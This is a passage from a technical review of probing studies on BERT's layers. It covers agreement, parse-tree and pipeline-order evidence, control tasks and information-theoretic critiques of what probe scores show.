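|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 90.9 | 94.4 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 95.5 | 94.1 |
| 1 | 5.2 | 40.4 | 53.0 | 72.4 | 75.7 | 73.8 | 62.8 |
| 2 | 7.7 | 23.2 | 33.0 | 53.0 | 58.7 | 58.0 | 51.1 |
| 3 | 10.5 | 21.5 | 29.1 | 43.5 | 48.9 | 50.3 | 46.0 |
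| 4 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 30.1 | 41.1 | 45.5 | 48.9 | 46.4 |

With no attractor, the probe is nearly as accurate at layer 1 as at any other layer. With one attractor, its accuracy at layer 1 is only 40.4%, which is below chance, so it must often be relying on the wrong noun. Accuracy rises to 75.7% at layer 8 and then falls. With three or four attractors, it peaks at layer 9. Jawahar and colleagues conclude that BERT needs its deeper layers to handle long-distance dependencies.

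This is stronger evidence than the part-of-speech scores about what the middle layers do. Any information the probe finds at the mask must have come from other words, so the jump between layers 4 and 8 means that information either reached the mask or became readable there in those layers. We can't tell from the scores which of these happened, or which heads or intermediate words carried the information.

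Goldberg, whose earlier work Jawahar and colleagues cite, found that BERT does surprisingly well on agreement when researchers test its own predictions. The low scores in the last two rows are therefore not evidence that BERT itself gets such sentences wrong. A probe trained at the mask may rely on a simpler cue than the one BERT's output component uses.

### Phrases and parse trees

Jawahar and colleagues also asked whether phrases of the same type, such as noun phrases or verb phrases, have similar vectors. They took 3,000 labelled phrases and 500 other stretches of text, and built a vector for each from the hidden states of its first and last tokens. A clustering algorithm sorted these vectors into ten groups without using the labels. They measured how well the groups matched the real phrase types on a scale from 0 (no relation) to 1 (a perfect match).

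The clusters matched phrase types best at layer 1, with a score of 0.38. The score fell steadily to 0.16 at layer 8 and hardly changed after that. The top-level phrase task peaked later, at layer 7, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. Clustering picks up whatever differs most between the vectors, while a trained probe can find a property that accounts for only a small part of the difference. A probe may therefore still detect phrase type in the middle layers, even if other information dominates the vectors there. The clustering also used short phrases, while the top-level phrase task concerns the outline of a whole sentence.

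Neither test recovers a full parse tree, but Hewitt and Manning's structural probe, also from 2019, was designed to. A dependency tree links each word to the word it depends on, and the distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *Understanding Representations from Pre-trained Language Models*, a university lecture (Vu, 2019), illustrates the method with the sentence "The chef who ran to the store was out of food". The sentence contains the consecutive words "the store was out of food", but the chef has no food. In a tree that links "store" to "ran", "ran" to "chef" and "chef" to "was", "chef" is one link from "was" and "store" is three.

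The probe learns one matrix $B$, which it applies to the hidden states $h_i$ and $h_j$ of two words. It predicts their distance in the tree as the squared distance between the results:

$$d_B(h_i,h_j)^2 = \lVert B(h_i-h_j)\rVert^2$$

A related probe predicts how deep a word lies in the tree from the squared length of its transformed vector:

$$\text{depth}(i) \approx \lVert Bh_i\rVert^2$$

Squaring makes it possible to fit any tree exactly, given enough dimensions. Put the root at the origin and give every link its own direction, at right angles to all the others. Each word's vector is then the vector of its head plus one step in a new direction. For the four words above, this gives

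$$\text{was}=(0,0,0),\quad \text{chef}=(1,0,0),\quad \text{ran}=(1,1,0),\quad \text{store}=(1,1,1)$$

The squared distance between "store" and "was" is $1+1+1=3$, which is the number of links between them. The squared length of "store" is also 3, which is its depth below the root.

Unsquared distances cannot do this even for some small trees. If a word has three dependents, each is one link from the word and two links from the other dependents. Unsquared distances could match these counts only if every pair of dependents lay on exactly opposite sides of the word, which is impossible for three dependents.

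A researcher can read a tree from the predictions by linking each pair of words with a predicted distance of about one. In each linked pair, the word with the greater predicted depth is the dependent. This gives the tree's shape and the direction of each link, but not the name of the relation, such as subject or object. Jawahar and colleagues report that Hewitt and Manning could consistently recover parse trees from a linear transformation of the hidden states, and did so better than from word vectors without context.

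As in edge probing, any information the probe recovers about the relation between "chef" and "was" must already be in their two vectors. But the probe learns $B$ from sentences with known parse trees, so the result shows only that the vectors have the geometry of a tree after $B$ transforms them. It doesn't show that BERT uses that geometry.

Jawahar and colleagues looked for trees in another way, without training a probe to predict them. They tried to reconstruct BERT's vector for a sentence from its words and a "role" for each word:

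$$\hat{v} = M\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a vector for word $i$, based on BERT's own word embeddings, and $r_i$ is a learned vector for the word's role. The product $f_i \otimes r_i$ contains every entry of $f_i$ multiplied by every entry of $r_i$, and $M$ is a learned matrix that resizes the sum to match BERT's vector. Different versions defined a word's role as its place counted from the left, its place counted from the right, both counts together, its position in a parse tree, or its position in a random tree. Another version gave all the words the same role. If one kind of role leads to a closer reconstruction than the others, BERT's vector probably combines the words in a similar way.

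Parse-tree roles gave the smallest error at every layer from 5 to 12. At layer 12, the mean squared error was 0.0278 with parse trees, 0.0305 with left-to-right order and 0.0340 with random trees. The lead over random trees suggests that grammatical structure helped, not just tree-shaped roles. In layers 1 to 4, simple word order did as well or slightly better. The change around layer 5 roughly coincides with the large improvements on top-level phrases, word swaps and agreement. However, the comparison covered only six schemes, and an untried one might fit better.

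### Why the last layer is rarely the best

In nine of the ten sentence-level tasks, the best layer lies below layer 12. The gap between the best layer and layer 12 ranges from half a point for tense to more than 20 points for sentence length and word content. Liu and colleagues' part-of-speech probes did best at layer 6, and Jawahar and colleagues' agreement probes did best at layers 8 and 9.

Tenney, Xia and colleagues link the weakness of the top layers to an earlier finding by Peters and colleagues that a language model's last layers may become too specialised in predicting the next word. BERT predicts masked words instead, but the finding fits de Vries and colleagues' suggestion that BERT's final vectors lose general information because they have to map back to particular word pieces.

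The word-content scores are consistent with this account. They fall from 69.8 at layer 4 to 42.8 at layer 11, then rise to 49.1 at layer 12. One would expect this pattern if the middle layers replace details about particular words with more general information about the sentence, and the last layer has to get back to particular words. The evidence is indirect, however, because the scores come from the classification token, which BERT does not use to fill in missing words.

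The exception among the ten tasks is detecting randomly replaced nouns and verbs. The probe for this task improves through almost every layer and scores highest at layer 12. The task resembles the part of pre-training in which BERT has to recover a randomly replaced token. A property close to the training objective can therefore remain easy to detect in the top layers while others become harder to detect.

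These findings don't give a fixed rule for choosing a layer. Liu and colleagues, as summarised by Jawahar and colleagues, found that the higher layers of recurrent models were more specialised for the training task, but saw no such pattern in Transformers. The best layer of BERT depends on the task, and a user can find it only by trying several layers or mixing them. The profiles also apply only to BERT before fine-tuning, so anyone who wants to know what a fine-tuned BERT encodes has to probe it again.

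### The middle layers in later studies

Many researchers have since run similar tests on BERT and other Transformers. *The Grammar of Transformers* (Graichen, de-Dios-Flores and Boleda, 2026) reviewed 337 articles about syntax in such models that appeared up to July 2025. Fifty-six of the studies with probes reported where in the model the probes did best, most often the middle layers.

This supports the 2019 results on syntax, with some limits. The studies usually describe syntactic information as strongest in the middle layers, not as confined to them. Graichen and colleagues note that researchers draw the line between "middle" and "upper" layers differently, so a peak at layer 8 or 9 of BERT-base might count as either. Because the review covers syntax, it doesn't test the claim that meaning is encoded in higher layers than syntax.

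The 56 studies are also less independent of each other than they might seem. BERT accounts for 30% of the results in the review, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Researchers tested only English in 69% of the articles. If many of the 56 studies probed the same few trained networks on similar English sentences, they would tend to find the same peak even if other models peaked elsewhere.

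Graichen and colleagues also found that probes recovered syntactic information in 85% of 147 studies, though they warn that researchers may publish positive results more readily than negative ones. Probes succeeded about equally often for different kinds of syntax, but the models' accuracy at choosing the grammatical sentence varied. On BLiMP, a set of English sentence pairs in which only one sentence is grammatical, the median accuracy was above 85% for every type of agreement and below 75% for quantifiers and several other phenomena that involve both grammar and meaning. Graichen and colleagues take this mismatch as further evidence that a successful probe alone doesn't reliably show how well a model represents syntax or whether the model uses it.

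## Do the layers follow an order from syntax to semantics?

The evidence supports only part of the pipeline claim. Probes for surface properties, such as which word a sentence contains, perform best at lower layers than other probes do. Whether BERT handles syntax at lower layers than meaning is much less clear, because the order changes with the measure of depth, the test examples and how linguists define the task. Niu and colleagues make the most detailed case against the claim. They re-analysed the 2019 results and then tested BERT again with their own probe.

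### How well the ten sentence tasks fit the order

Jawahar and colleagues drew their conclusion by looking at a table of scores. Niu and colleagues measured the fit with Kendall's τ, which compares the tasks two at a time. A pair of tasks agrees with the pipeline if the task from the later stage also has the higher best layer, and disagrees if it has the lower one. The version of τ that allows for ties is

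$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(N - T_1)(N - T_2)}}$$

where $C$ pairs agree, $D$ pairs disagree, $N$ is the number of all pairs, $T_1$ counts the pairs from the same stage and $T_2$ the pairs with the same best layer. A value near 1 means that the best layers follow the order closely, and a value near 0 means that they show no tendency either way.

The ten tasks form 45 pairs, of which 14 share a stage and 5 share a best layer. Among the rest, 24 agree with the order from surface to syntax to semantics and 3 disagree, so

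$$\tau = \frac{24 - 3}{\sqrt{31 \times 40}} = 0.596$$

This moderate correlation depends heavily on the two surface tasks. Both peak at lower layers than all eight other tasks, which accounts for 16 of the 24 agreeing pairs. In the remaining pairs, which match a semantic task with a syntactic one, the semantic task peaks at a higher layer in eight, a lower layer in three and the same layer in four. Without the surface tasks, the correlation drops to 0.269, which could easily arise by chance with only eight tasks.

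Niu and colleagues also gave each task its own layer, choosing the assignment with the highest product of accuracies. This moved tense from layer 9 to layer 5 and the word-swap task from layer 9 to layer 11. The correlation was then 0.455 for all ten tasks and 0.049 without the surface tasks.

The result also depends on which tasks count as semantic. One of the paper's reviewers questioned the labels, and Niu and colleagues agree that tense, subject number and object number are arguably grammatical. If those three tasks moved to the syntactic group, the two remaining semantic tasks would peak at layers 9 and 12, at or above the peak of every syntactic task, and τ would rise to about 0.60. Two tasks are too few to establish an order, but the weak correlation is partly due to how Jawahar and colleagues sorted their tasks.

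### Late tasks or spread-out tasks?

Niu and colleagues then examined Tenney and colleagues' eight edge-probing tasks, placing semantic proto-roles and relation classification last in the order. The centre of gravity correlates only weakly with this order (r = 0.319, p = 0.44). If there were no relation, a correlation at least this strong would still appear 44% of the time. But the expected layer correlates with the order very strongly (r = 0.933, p = 0.0005).

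Niu and colleagues argue that the second figure, the expected layer, doesn't measure where a task is located. It can be high just because a task's improvements are spread over many layers. If they are right, the figure is weaker evidence for the pipeline than it looks.

Consider two invented tasks in a 24-layer model. The first makes 80% of its improvement at layer 1 and the rest in equal steps over layers 2 to 24, whose average is 13. The second makes only 40% at layer 1 and spreads the other 60% in the same way. Their expected layers are

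$$0.8(1) + 0.2(13) = 3.4 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.4(1) + 0.6(13) = 8.2$$

The second task appears almost five layers deeper, although layer 1 contributes the most to both.

The real scores have a similar shape, since every task makes its largest gain within the first four layers. Niu and colleagues measured how concentrated each task's improvements are by calculating how far they diverge from an even spread across layers. Concentration falls steadily along the pipeline order (r = −0.869, p = 0.005). For the last three tasks, coreference, semantic proto-roles and relation classification, they conclude that the improvements don't indicate any particular location. Spread also correlates strongly with task difficulty, so differences in difficulty could make semantic tasks appear to be handled in deeper layers.

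Their objection that layers have no fixed spacing applies here too. Suppose one task makes half its improvement at layer 1 and half at layer 9, while another makes all of it at layer 4. Their averages are 5 and 4. If layers 5 to 9 hardly change the vectors, a scale based on the amount of change might place layer 9 at 5 and leave layers 1 to 4 where they are. The first task's average would then be 3, below the second's. This objection seems weaker than the one about spread, because the number of layers a vector has passed through is a real count, although the average can't be read as an amount of processing.

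To avoid averaging layer numbers, Niu and colleagues ranked the 24 layers by how much each improved results on a task, then computed τ between those ranks and depth. A high τ means that the gains shrink steadily from the bottom layer to the top, so a task that needs deep layers should have a low τ. They had to read the ranks from bars in published charts that have no scale.

| Task, in pipeline order | τ between rank of improvement and depth |
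|---|---|
| Part of speech | 0.659 |
| Constituents | 0.413 |
| Dependencies | 0.493 |
| Entities | 0.377 |
| Semantic roles | 0.333 |
| Coreference | 0.428 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 0.370 |
| Relation classification | 0.261 |

The values tend to decrease from the earlier steps to the later ones (r = −0.793, p = 0.02), but not steadily. Coreference, supposedly one of the last steps, has a slightly higher value than constituents, one of the first.

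Concentration fits the order slightly better than depth does, with a correlation of −0.869 against −0.793. Niu and colleagues conclude that the data are equally consistent with surface, syntactic and semantic information running in parallel through all the layers, with the semantic information spread more evenly. With eight tasks, the two correlations are too close to favour either explanation. It is therefore fair to call the pipeline claim "inconclusive", as they do, but these figures don't show that there is no order.

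### A probe that weights tokens and layers

The 2019 probes had two restrictions that might have hidden some structure. Jawahar and colleagues read only the classification token, and Tenney and colleagues used the same mixing weights for every sentence. Niu and colleagues designed a probe called GridLoc that learns to weight both tokens and layers, and calculates new weights for each sentence:

1. For each layer $\ell$ of frozen BERT-base, a small recurrent network reads the hidden states $H^{(\ell)}$ and gives every token a weight.
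2. The probe uses these weights to average the layer's hidden states into one vector, $\hat{h}^{(\ell)}$.
3. It gives each layer a weight based on that vector.
4. It averages the layer vectors with the layer weights, and a small classifier predicts the label from the result.

In symbols:

$$a^{(\ell)} = \text{softmax}\!\left(w_{\text{token}} \cdot \text{RNN}(H^{(\ell)})\right), \qquad \hat{h}^{(\ell)} = \sum_t a^{(\ell)}_t h^{(\ell)}_t$$

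$$b = \text{softmax}\!\left(w_{\text{layer}} \cdot \hat{h}^{(\ell)}\right), \qquad \tilde{h} = \sum_\ell b_\ell\, \hat{h}^{(\ell)}$$

The first softmax runs over tokens and the second over layers. Niu and colleagues trained GridLoc on the same ten sentence tasks. They repeated each task with 20 random seeds (starting points for the probe) and recorded the weights after each of 30 epochs (passes through the training data). This gave them 600 records per task.

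The correlation between the highest-weighted layer and the order from surface to syntax to semantics was 0.503 over all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. Both figures are close to those calculated from Jawahar and colleagues' scores, although GridLoc reads every token and uses weights instead of accuracy. The 600 records reduce the noise from training the probe, but they are not independent tests of the pipeline, because they all come from one trained BERT and the same ten tasks, and records from successive epochs of a run are closely related.

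The preferred layer also varied between sentences. Its standard deviation ranged from 0.58 layers for tree depth to 2.36 layers for tense, and exceeded one layer for six of the ten tasks. On the word-swap task, the standard deviation was 2.16 layers with one seed and 0.78 with another. Only the first seed produced a cluster of sentences for which layer 12 had the highest weight. In one run on the random-replacement task, the average weights didn't settle until about epoch 15.

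Token weights were much more stable. For nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc usually put most of its weight on the same token at every layer, and the choice made linguistic sense:

| Task | Token with most of the weight |
|---|---|
| Length of the sentence | The classification token |
| Which word the sentence contains | The word in question |
| Tense | The verb, or the word piece with its ending, such as "ed" |
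| Number of the subject or object | The noun, or the word piece with its ending |
| Neighbouring words swapped | The swapped words |
| Sequence of top-level phrases | The first one or two words |
| Noun or verb replaced | The replaced word |
| Joined clauses swapped | The conjunction between them |

These findings suggest that, for many properties, it is easier to say at which word BERT holds the information than at which layer.

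The exception was tree depth, for which GridLoc gave the most weight to different kinds of words at different layers. On average, prepositions received their highest weight at layer 3.19, verbs at 5.03, pronouns at 6.68, punctuation at 7.18 and nouns at 7.33. The probe had no part-of-speech labels, so Niu and colleagues take the pattern as evidence that BERT represents parts of speech. They also argue that the pattern contradicts the pipeline, because information from a single stage seems to occupy several layers.

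That second conclusion is tentative. Niu and colleagues say it is unclear how the pattern relates to tree depth. Prepositions such as "to", "of" and "at" are a small set of very common words, so the probe may simply recognise them by their word pieces at low layers. The token weights at each layer also sum to one, so the layer where prepositions have their highest weight depends partly on how much weight the other words receive at each layer.

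### Can attention weights show what matters?

GridLoc's weights are a form of attention, and its results mean little unless high weights mark where useful information is. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that researchers dispute whether attention weights do this, but they argue that attention has generally been a good indicator of importance. They also argue that attention weights don't overfit, because training doesn't optimise them directly.

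The second argument is not convincing. The same training procedure adjusts the weights and the classifier, so the weights can also adapt to accidents of the training data. The differences between seeds suggest that the weights reflect something other than BERT. BERT is frozen, so a new seed changes only the probe. If two seeds favour different layers for the same sentences, at least part of the layer preference comes from the probe.

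Redundancy between layers, which also makes mixing weights hard to interpret, would explain this variation well. Single-layer probes for tense score almost equally well from layer 6 to layer 11, and tense is also the task on which GridLoc's preferred layer varies most. If redundancy is the cause, the variation may be only weak evidence of differences in how BERT processes particular sentences.

Neither GridLoc nor mixing weights can settle whether syntax and semantics share the same layers. A more direct test would remove the layer with the highest weight and measure how far the probe's score falls. For now, the stronger evidence against a clear boundary is that two methods agree, since the accuracies of separate probes and GridLoc's weights both fail to separate the syntactic tasks from the semantic ones.

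### The distance between words

Another explanation for the pipeline order is that semantic tasks often concern words that are further apart. Slobodkin and colleagues tested this using context length, which they define as the distance from the start of the first span in an example to the end of the last. They trained cumulative probes on all the data and calculated the expected layer separately for short and long test examples. For coreference, semantic roles, dependencies and relation classification, the expected layer rose as they included longer examples.

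Differences in context length can reverse the order of two tasks, even when BERT and the probes stay the same. Within every range of context lengths, dependencies had a lower expected layer than entities. But when all the dependency examples had a context length of nine or more and all the entity examples had a context length of three to five, dependencies had the higher expected layer.

Slobodkin and colleagues then applied one task's distribution of lengths to another and measured the gap again. One gap, initially almost zero, grew more than 50-fold, a change of 1.24 layers. Another shrank by 86%, or 0.73 layers. By varying the lengths independently for each of seven tasks, they could put the tasks in 196 different orders.

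Seven tasks can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and varying the lengths of the examples can produce only 196 of them. One of the 196 runs from constituents through dependencies, semantic roles, relation classification and entities to coreference and proto-roles, which still puts syntax first. The layers may therefore still follow some real order. But a comparison between two tasks needs examples of similar length, and the 2019 order partly reflects the datasets.

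### One task, several depths

The pipeline claim also assumes that a task such as part-of-speech tagging has one depth. De Vries and colleagues examined this assumption in their Dutch model, BERTje, and in multilingual BERT. Over whole tasks, they found roughly the familiar order, with the most useful layers usually between 5 and 9. The weights for multilingual BERT always peaked earlier than those for BERTje. They place entities before dependencies, unlike Tenney and colleagues. Slobodkin and colleagues could reverse the order of these same two tasks by changing the lengths.

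Within part-of-speech tagging, the order was less consistent. De Vries and colleagues studied the words that at least one of their single-layer probes got wrong. Scores for closed classes (grammatical words such as pronouns and determiners) generally rose over the first six layers and then stayed level. Nouns and names reached high scores early, while verbs kept improving over more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in later layers.

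The kinds of mistakes changed too. Probes on the lower half of the model more often confused verbs with determiners, and those on the upper half more often confused nouns with adjectives. The tags for some words went from right to wrong and back to right across the layers. For example, BERTje's probes correctly tagged "Duitstalig" ("German-speaking") as an adjective in the earliest layers, as a name in layers 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9, and as an adjective again after that. De Vries and colleagues suggest that the middle layers group the word by its meaning, which resembles that of a name.

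Both this study and GridLoc's tree-depth results suggest that part-of-speech information is spread over several layers. GridLoc's weights peaked at lower layers for verbs than for nouns, however, while the Dutch probes needed more layers to recognise verbs. The two studies measure different things, so their results don't establish a common order for the parts of speech.

The way linguists define a task can also change its depth in the model. *A Matter of Framing* compares several systems for labelling semantic roles. In "John gave Mary a book", VerbNet labels John as the agent, Mary as the recipient and the book as the theme. PropBank uses numbered roles that stay closer to syntax. FrameNet sorts verbs into types of situation and gives each type its own roles, such as buyer and seller for a purchase.

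All three systems used the same English sentences, so differences in the text couldn't explain differences between the layer profiles. The probes used multilingual BERT, with separate mixing weights for the verb and the participant. They predicted the correct role in 92% to 96% of the English cases.

For the participant, the weights were concentrated on much the same layers as for dependency parsing, whichever system supplied the labels. For the verb, the PropBank probe again used those layers, but the VerbNet and FrameNet probes relied more on lower layers, where other probes found the word's identity. This makes sense because VerbNet and FrameNet assign roles according to the verb's group, and a probe needs the verb's identity to find its group. But it conflicts with a simple order from syntax to meaning, since the probes for the labels that depend more on meaning used lower layers.

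The German results support this explanation. The German PropBank labels had been converted from FrameNet labels, and the German PropBank probe treated the verb much as the FrameNet probe did. The same label name can therefore stand for different tasks in two languages. However, the German dataset was small, and the probes were much less accurate, at 59% to 73%.

*A Matter of Framing* also suggests a possible reason why semantic proto-roles had no clear location in the 2019 results. Its probes predicted 11 proto-role properties separately, such as whether a participant acted deliberately or was destroyed. Some properties, mostly those typical of an agent, followed the layer pattern of dependency parsing on the participant's side, while others did not. A single profile for all the properties would obscure these differences.

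The study still found a broad order across all its tasks. Identifying simple word-level properties relied on low layers, and judging whether one sentence follows from another relied on high ones. These results all come from mixing weights, which are an indirect measure.

### Evidence from other models

Probes find linguistic information at different depths even among BERT's close relatives. Fayyaz and colleagues found it mostly in the deeper layers of ELECTRA and in the earlier layers of XLNet, two models with different pre-training objectives from BERT's. An order shared by many models would therefore have to be relative, with one property below another but neither at a fixed layer.

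In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) looked for common patterns across six languages and 25 models, from BERT to the much larger Llama 3.1. They probed for a word's lemma, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share, and its inflection, the grammatical form that "walked" and "jumped" share.

In English, linear probes for the lemma were usually 80% to 100% accurate at the first layers, and their accuracy then declined. For DeBERTa-v3-large, another relative of BERT, it fell from about 90% to 30%. This fits the lowest step of the pipeline, in which surface information is strongest near the bottom, although the probes may largely have memorised the lemmas. Probes for inflection were 90% to 100% accurate at every layer, so their results don't place inflection at any particular depth.

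Probes that read a word's own vector can identify its inflection at any layer. So, as with word content, the rise towards layer 9 in Jawahar and colleagues' tense results may show when information about the verb reaches the classification token, rather than when BERT computes the tense.

Li and Subramani also claim in the 2025 version that lemma information becomes less linear in deeper layers, so that a small neural network can still recover it when a linear probe can't. But their results conflict, with higher lemma accuracy for the neural network in one analysis and for the linear probe in another. The conference version, Li and Subramani (2026), again reports that lexical identity weakens with depth and that inflection remains linearly decodable throughout. Neither version compares syntax with semantics, so the finding that 25 models behave alike does not confirm the whole pipeline.

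The best recent evidence for a shared order concerns word meaning. In *Where meaning lives*, Tikhomirova and Wulff (2026) probed ten models, including BERT-large, for 58 properties of English words, such as how familiar or concrete a word is, how positive it feels and how often it occurs. Most of the properties came from people's ratings or reaction times.

Because a word's vectors depend on its context, Tikhomirova and Wulff obtained them in three ways. They gave the model a word such as "storm" alone, put it into the question "What is the meaning of the word storm?", or averaged its vectors over 50 sentences from the web. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to predict the ratings and subtracted from its score the score of a probe trained on shuffled ratings.

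The choice of method changed where the information was found about as much as switching models did. Isolated words gave sharper peaks at later layers, while words in context gave higher scores and much flatter profiles, with probes reaching 80% to 90% of their best score over large parts of the network. A researcher who used only isolated words would have concluded that meaning is far more localised.

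The relative order of the properties was more stable. Tikhomirova and Wulff calculated a centre of mass for each property after subtracting the score of its worst layer, which removes the part of the score that every layer shares. Word frequency tended to come early, while concreteness and emotional qualities came later. With averaged contexts, the rank correlation between any two models' orders was above 0.30 and reached more than 0.70 between models of the same type. The agreement remained when Tikhomirova and Wulff left out properties calculated from text, such as frequency.

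Flat profiles can still share an order, because one property can have a slightly higher centre than another in most models even if probes can recover both from almost every layer. The order therefore reflects small shifts in emphasis rather than separate stages. The results support an order from word frequency to emotional meaning, but they can't show whether syntax comes before either, because all 58 properties belong to single words and none is syntactic.

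## What does a high probe score at a layer prove?

A high score proves that a certain kind of probe, given enough labelled examples, can learn to predict a property from that layer's vectors. It doesn't prove that BERT organised the vectors around the property, because the probe may have learned much of the task from its training examples. Researchers disagree about how to separate what BERT encoded from what the probe learned, and some deny that the distinction makes sense.

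In part-of-speech tagging, Liu and colleagues' probe got about 90% of tags right from layer 0. A probe could do this by simply learning a dictionary in which "farmer" is a noun and "the" is a determiner, which would only require the vectors to differ enough for the probe to tell the words apart. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) makes the more general point that if vectors preserve all of the input, a powerful enough probe with enough data can learn any task from them. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

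### Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang give it a second task with random labels, called a control task. For part of speech, they build it as follows:

1. For each distinct word in the corpus, draw one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, as in the real data.
2. Give every occurrence of the word that tag, whatever the sentence.
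3. Train the same kind of probe on the same vectors with these labels, and test it on held-out sentences.

If "farmer" is randomly assigned the adverb tag, it keeps that tag wherever it appears. Grammar doesn't predict this tag, so the probe has to identify the word and memorise its tag. It can do no better than chance on words that weren't in the training data.

Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

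$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Hewitt and Liang tested ELMo, which has two contextual layers above its context-free word vectors. These are the percentages for probes on layer 1:

| Probe | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
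| One hidden layer, much narrower | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The 1,000-unit probe is 0.1 points better than the linear one at real tagging, but 21.6 points better at memorising random tags. Its slight lead at real tagging may therefore come from the probe's own ability to memorise. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to limit probes, but it didn't reliably make them more selective.

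A harder task is to find the word that each word depends on. The control labels for this task attach every occurrence of a given word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The simplest probe scored 89.0% on the real task, with a selectivity of 6.6, while a probe with one hidden layer scored 92.3%, with a selectivity of −0.7. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simplest probe misses some information about syntax, so a researcher may sometimes have to accept lower selectivity.

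### Which layer of ELMo is better for part of speech?

Several earlier studies had found that probes tag words more accurately from ELMo's layer 1 than from layer 2. Hewitt and Liang found the same small difference in accuracy, but selectivity was higher for layer 2. The table gives their results for linear probes, including those on an untrained recurrent network that reads ELMo's word vectors.

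| Vectors | Part of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo layer 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo layer 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

Probes on layer 1 are 0.6 points more accurate than probes on layer 2, but 5.4 points less selective. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from layer 1, which is closer to the word vectors, and that probes use it as a clue to part of speech. So layer 2 might represent part of speech as well or better, even though its probes make more mistakes.

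This is a good reason to distrust the 0.6-point lead, but it doesn't show that layer 2 is better. Layer 2's higher selectivity comes entirely from its lower control score. A layer can gain selectivity just by making words harder to recognise, without representing grammar any better.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) objects to control tasks themselves. It points out that giving each word one fixed label removes the ambiguity of real language and makes a lookup table the best possible solution. It also questions why a probe should lose credit for memorising, since memory is part of knowing a language.

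*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found a case where selectivity seems misleading. Its prompting method scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real tags. That would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The study questions the assumption that the vectors contribute nothing when the labels are random. The vectors do identify the words, which is most of what a control task requires.

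### Can information increase with depth?

Pimentel and colleagues go further and argue that a probe that finds a property in the vectors is no different from one that learns the task. Their argument has four premises.

**What vectors encode about a label is their mutual information with it.** Let $T$ be the label and $R$ the vector. The entropy $H(T)$ measures the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains for an ideal observer who knows the vector. Then

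$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R)$$

**A probe can only underestimate this amount.** The probe's cross-entropy, $H_q(T \mid R)$, is the average of $-\log_2$ of the probability it gives to the correct label. It can't be lower than the ideal observer's uncertainty, so

$$I(T;R) \ge H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

A better probe gives a closer estimate. Pimentel and colleagues therefore recommend the most accurate probe available, however complex it is.

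BERT computes its vectors from the sentence $S$ alone, so by the data-processing inequality, an ideal observer can't learn more about the label from the vectors than from $S$.

Two tokens in different contexts almost certainly get different vectors, because there are countably many sentences but uncountably many possible vectors. An ideal observer could then recover the sentence from its vectors, so BERT loses no information about the sentence.

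It follows that $I(T;S) = I(T;\text{BERT}(S))$, so BERT's vectors contain exactly as much information about syntax as the original sentence. Under this definition, Pimentel and colleagues call it "nonsensical" to search for syntax in the vectors.

As Alain and Bengio had pointed out, the third premise also applies from one layer to the next, because each layer is a function of the one before. If $X^{(\ell)}$ stands for all the hidden states at layer $\ell$ of BERT-base, then

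$$I(T;X^{(0)}) \ge I(T;X^{(1)}) \ge \dots \ge I(T;X^{(12)})$$

If a probe that reads every position does better at a higher layer, the information must therefore have become easier to extract.

However, most probes read only one or two positions, and attention can add information to a single position. A rising score there can reflect new information, easier extraction or both.

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) illustrated the effect of context alone. They kept ELMo's trained word vectors but replaced all the weights above them with random ones. Probes tagged 91.3% of words correctly from the word vectors and 95.7% from each of the two random layers. The random weights had learned nothing about grammar, so the improvement came from mixing in other words. In the trained model, the two layers scored 97.8% and 97.5%.

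Taken literally, the fourth premise implies that even a single position stops gaining information very early. If every layer-1 vector is unique to its sentence and position, an ideal observer could recover the whole sentence from any one of them. The improvement in Jawahar and colleagues' agreement probe between layers 4 and 8 would then come entirely from information becoming easier to extract. But this requires unlimited numerical precision, and Pimentel and colleagues say that they ignore rounding. A real probe can't use information about "farmer" that survives only many decimal places out.

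Their experiments also show how far real probes are from ideal observers. They compared multilingual BERT in 11 languages with fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence. For each estimate, they trained 50 networks and kept the best. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech was 3.61 bits without either vector, 0.39 bits given the fastText vector and 0.23 bits given the BERT vector. BERT's advantage over fastText was therefore 4.4% of the original uncertainty for part of speech, and it was 12.2% for the type of grammatical relation between two words.

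Probes predicted part of speech better from BERT than from fastText in only five of the 11 languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech remained with BERT, compared with 0.23 with fastText. In theory, BERT can't contain less information than fastText, because its vector identifies the word. Pimentel and colleagues attribute the result to the difficulty of learning from limited data, and conclude that researchers need a proper definition of "ease of extraction".

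### Measuring effort with description length

Voita and Titov measure ease of extraction by the number of bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the vectors. Suppose Alice has the labels and the vectors, and Bob has only the vectors. If a probe gives the correct labels high probabilities, Alice can encode them in few bits. But Bob needs the probe to decode them, so a complicated probe should add to the number of bits.

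One method, the online code, charges for the probe indirectly:

1. Alice and Bob agree on the probe's design, its starting values and how to train it. They divide the examples into blocks that end at 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and so on, up to 50% and 100% of the data.
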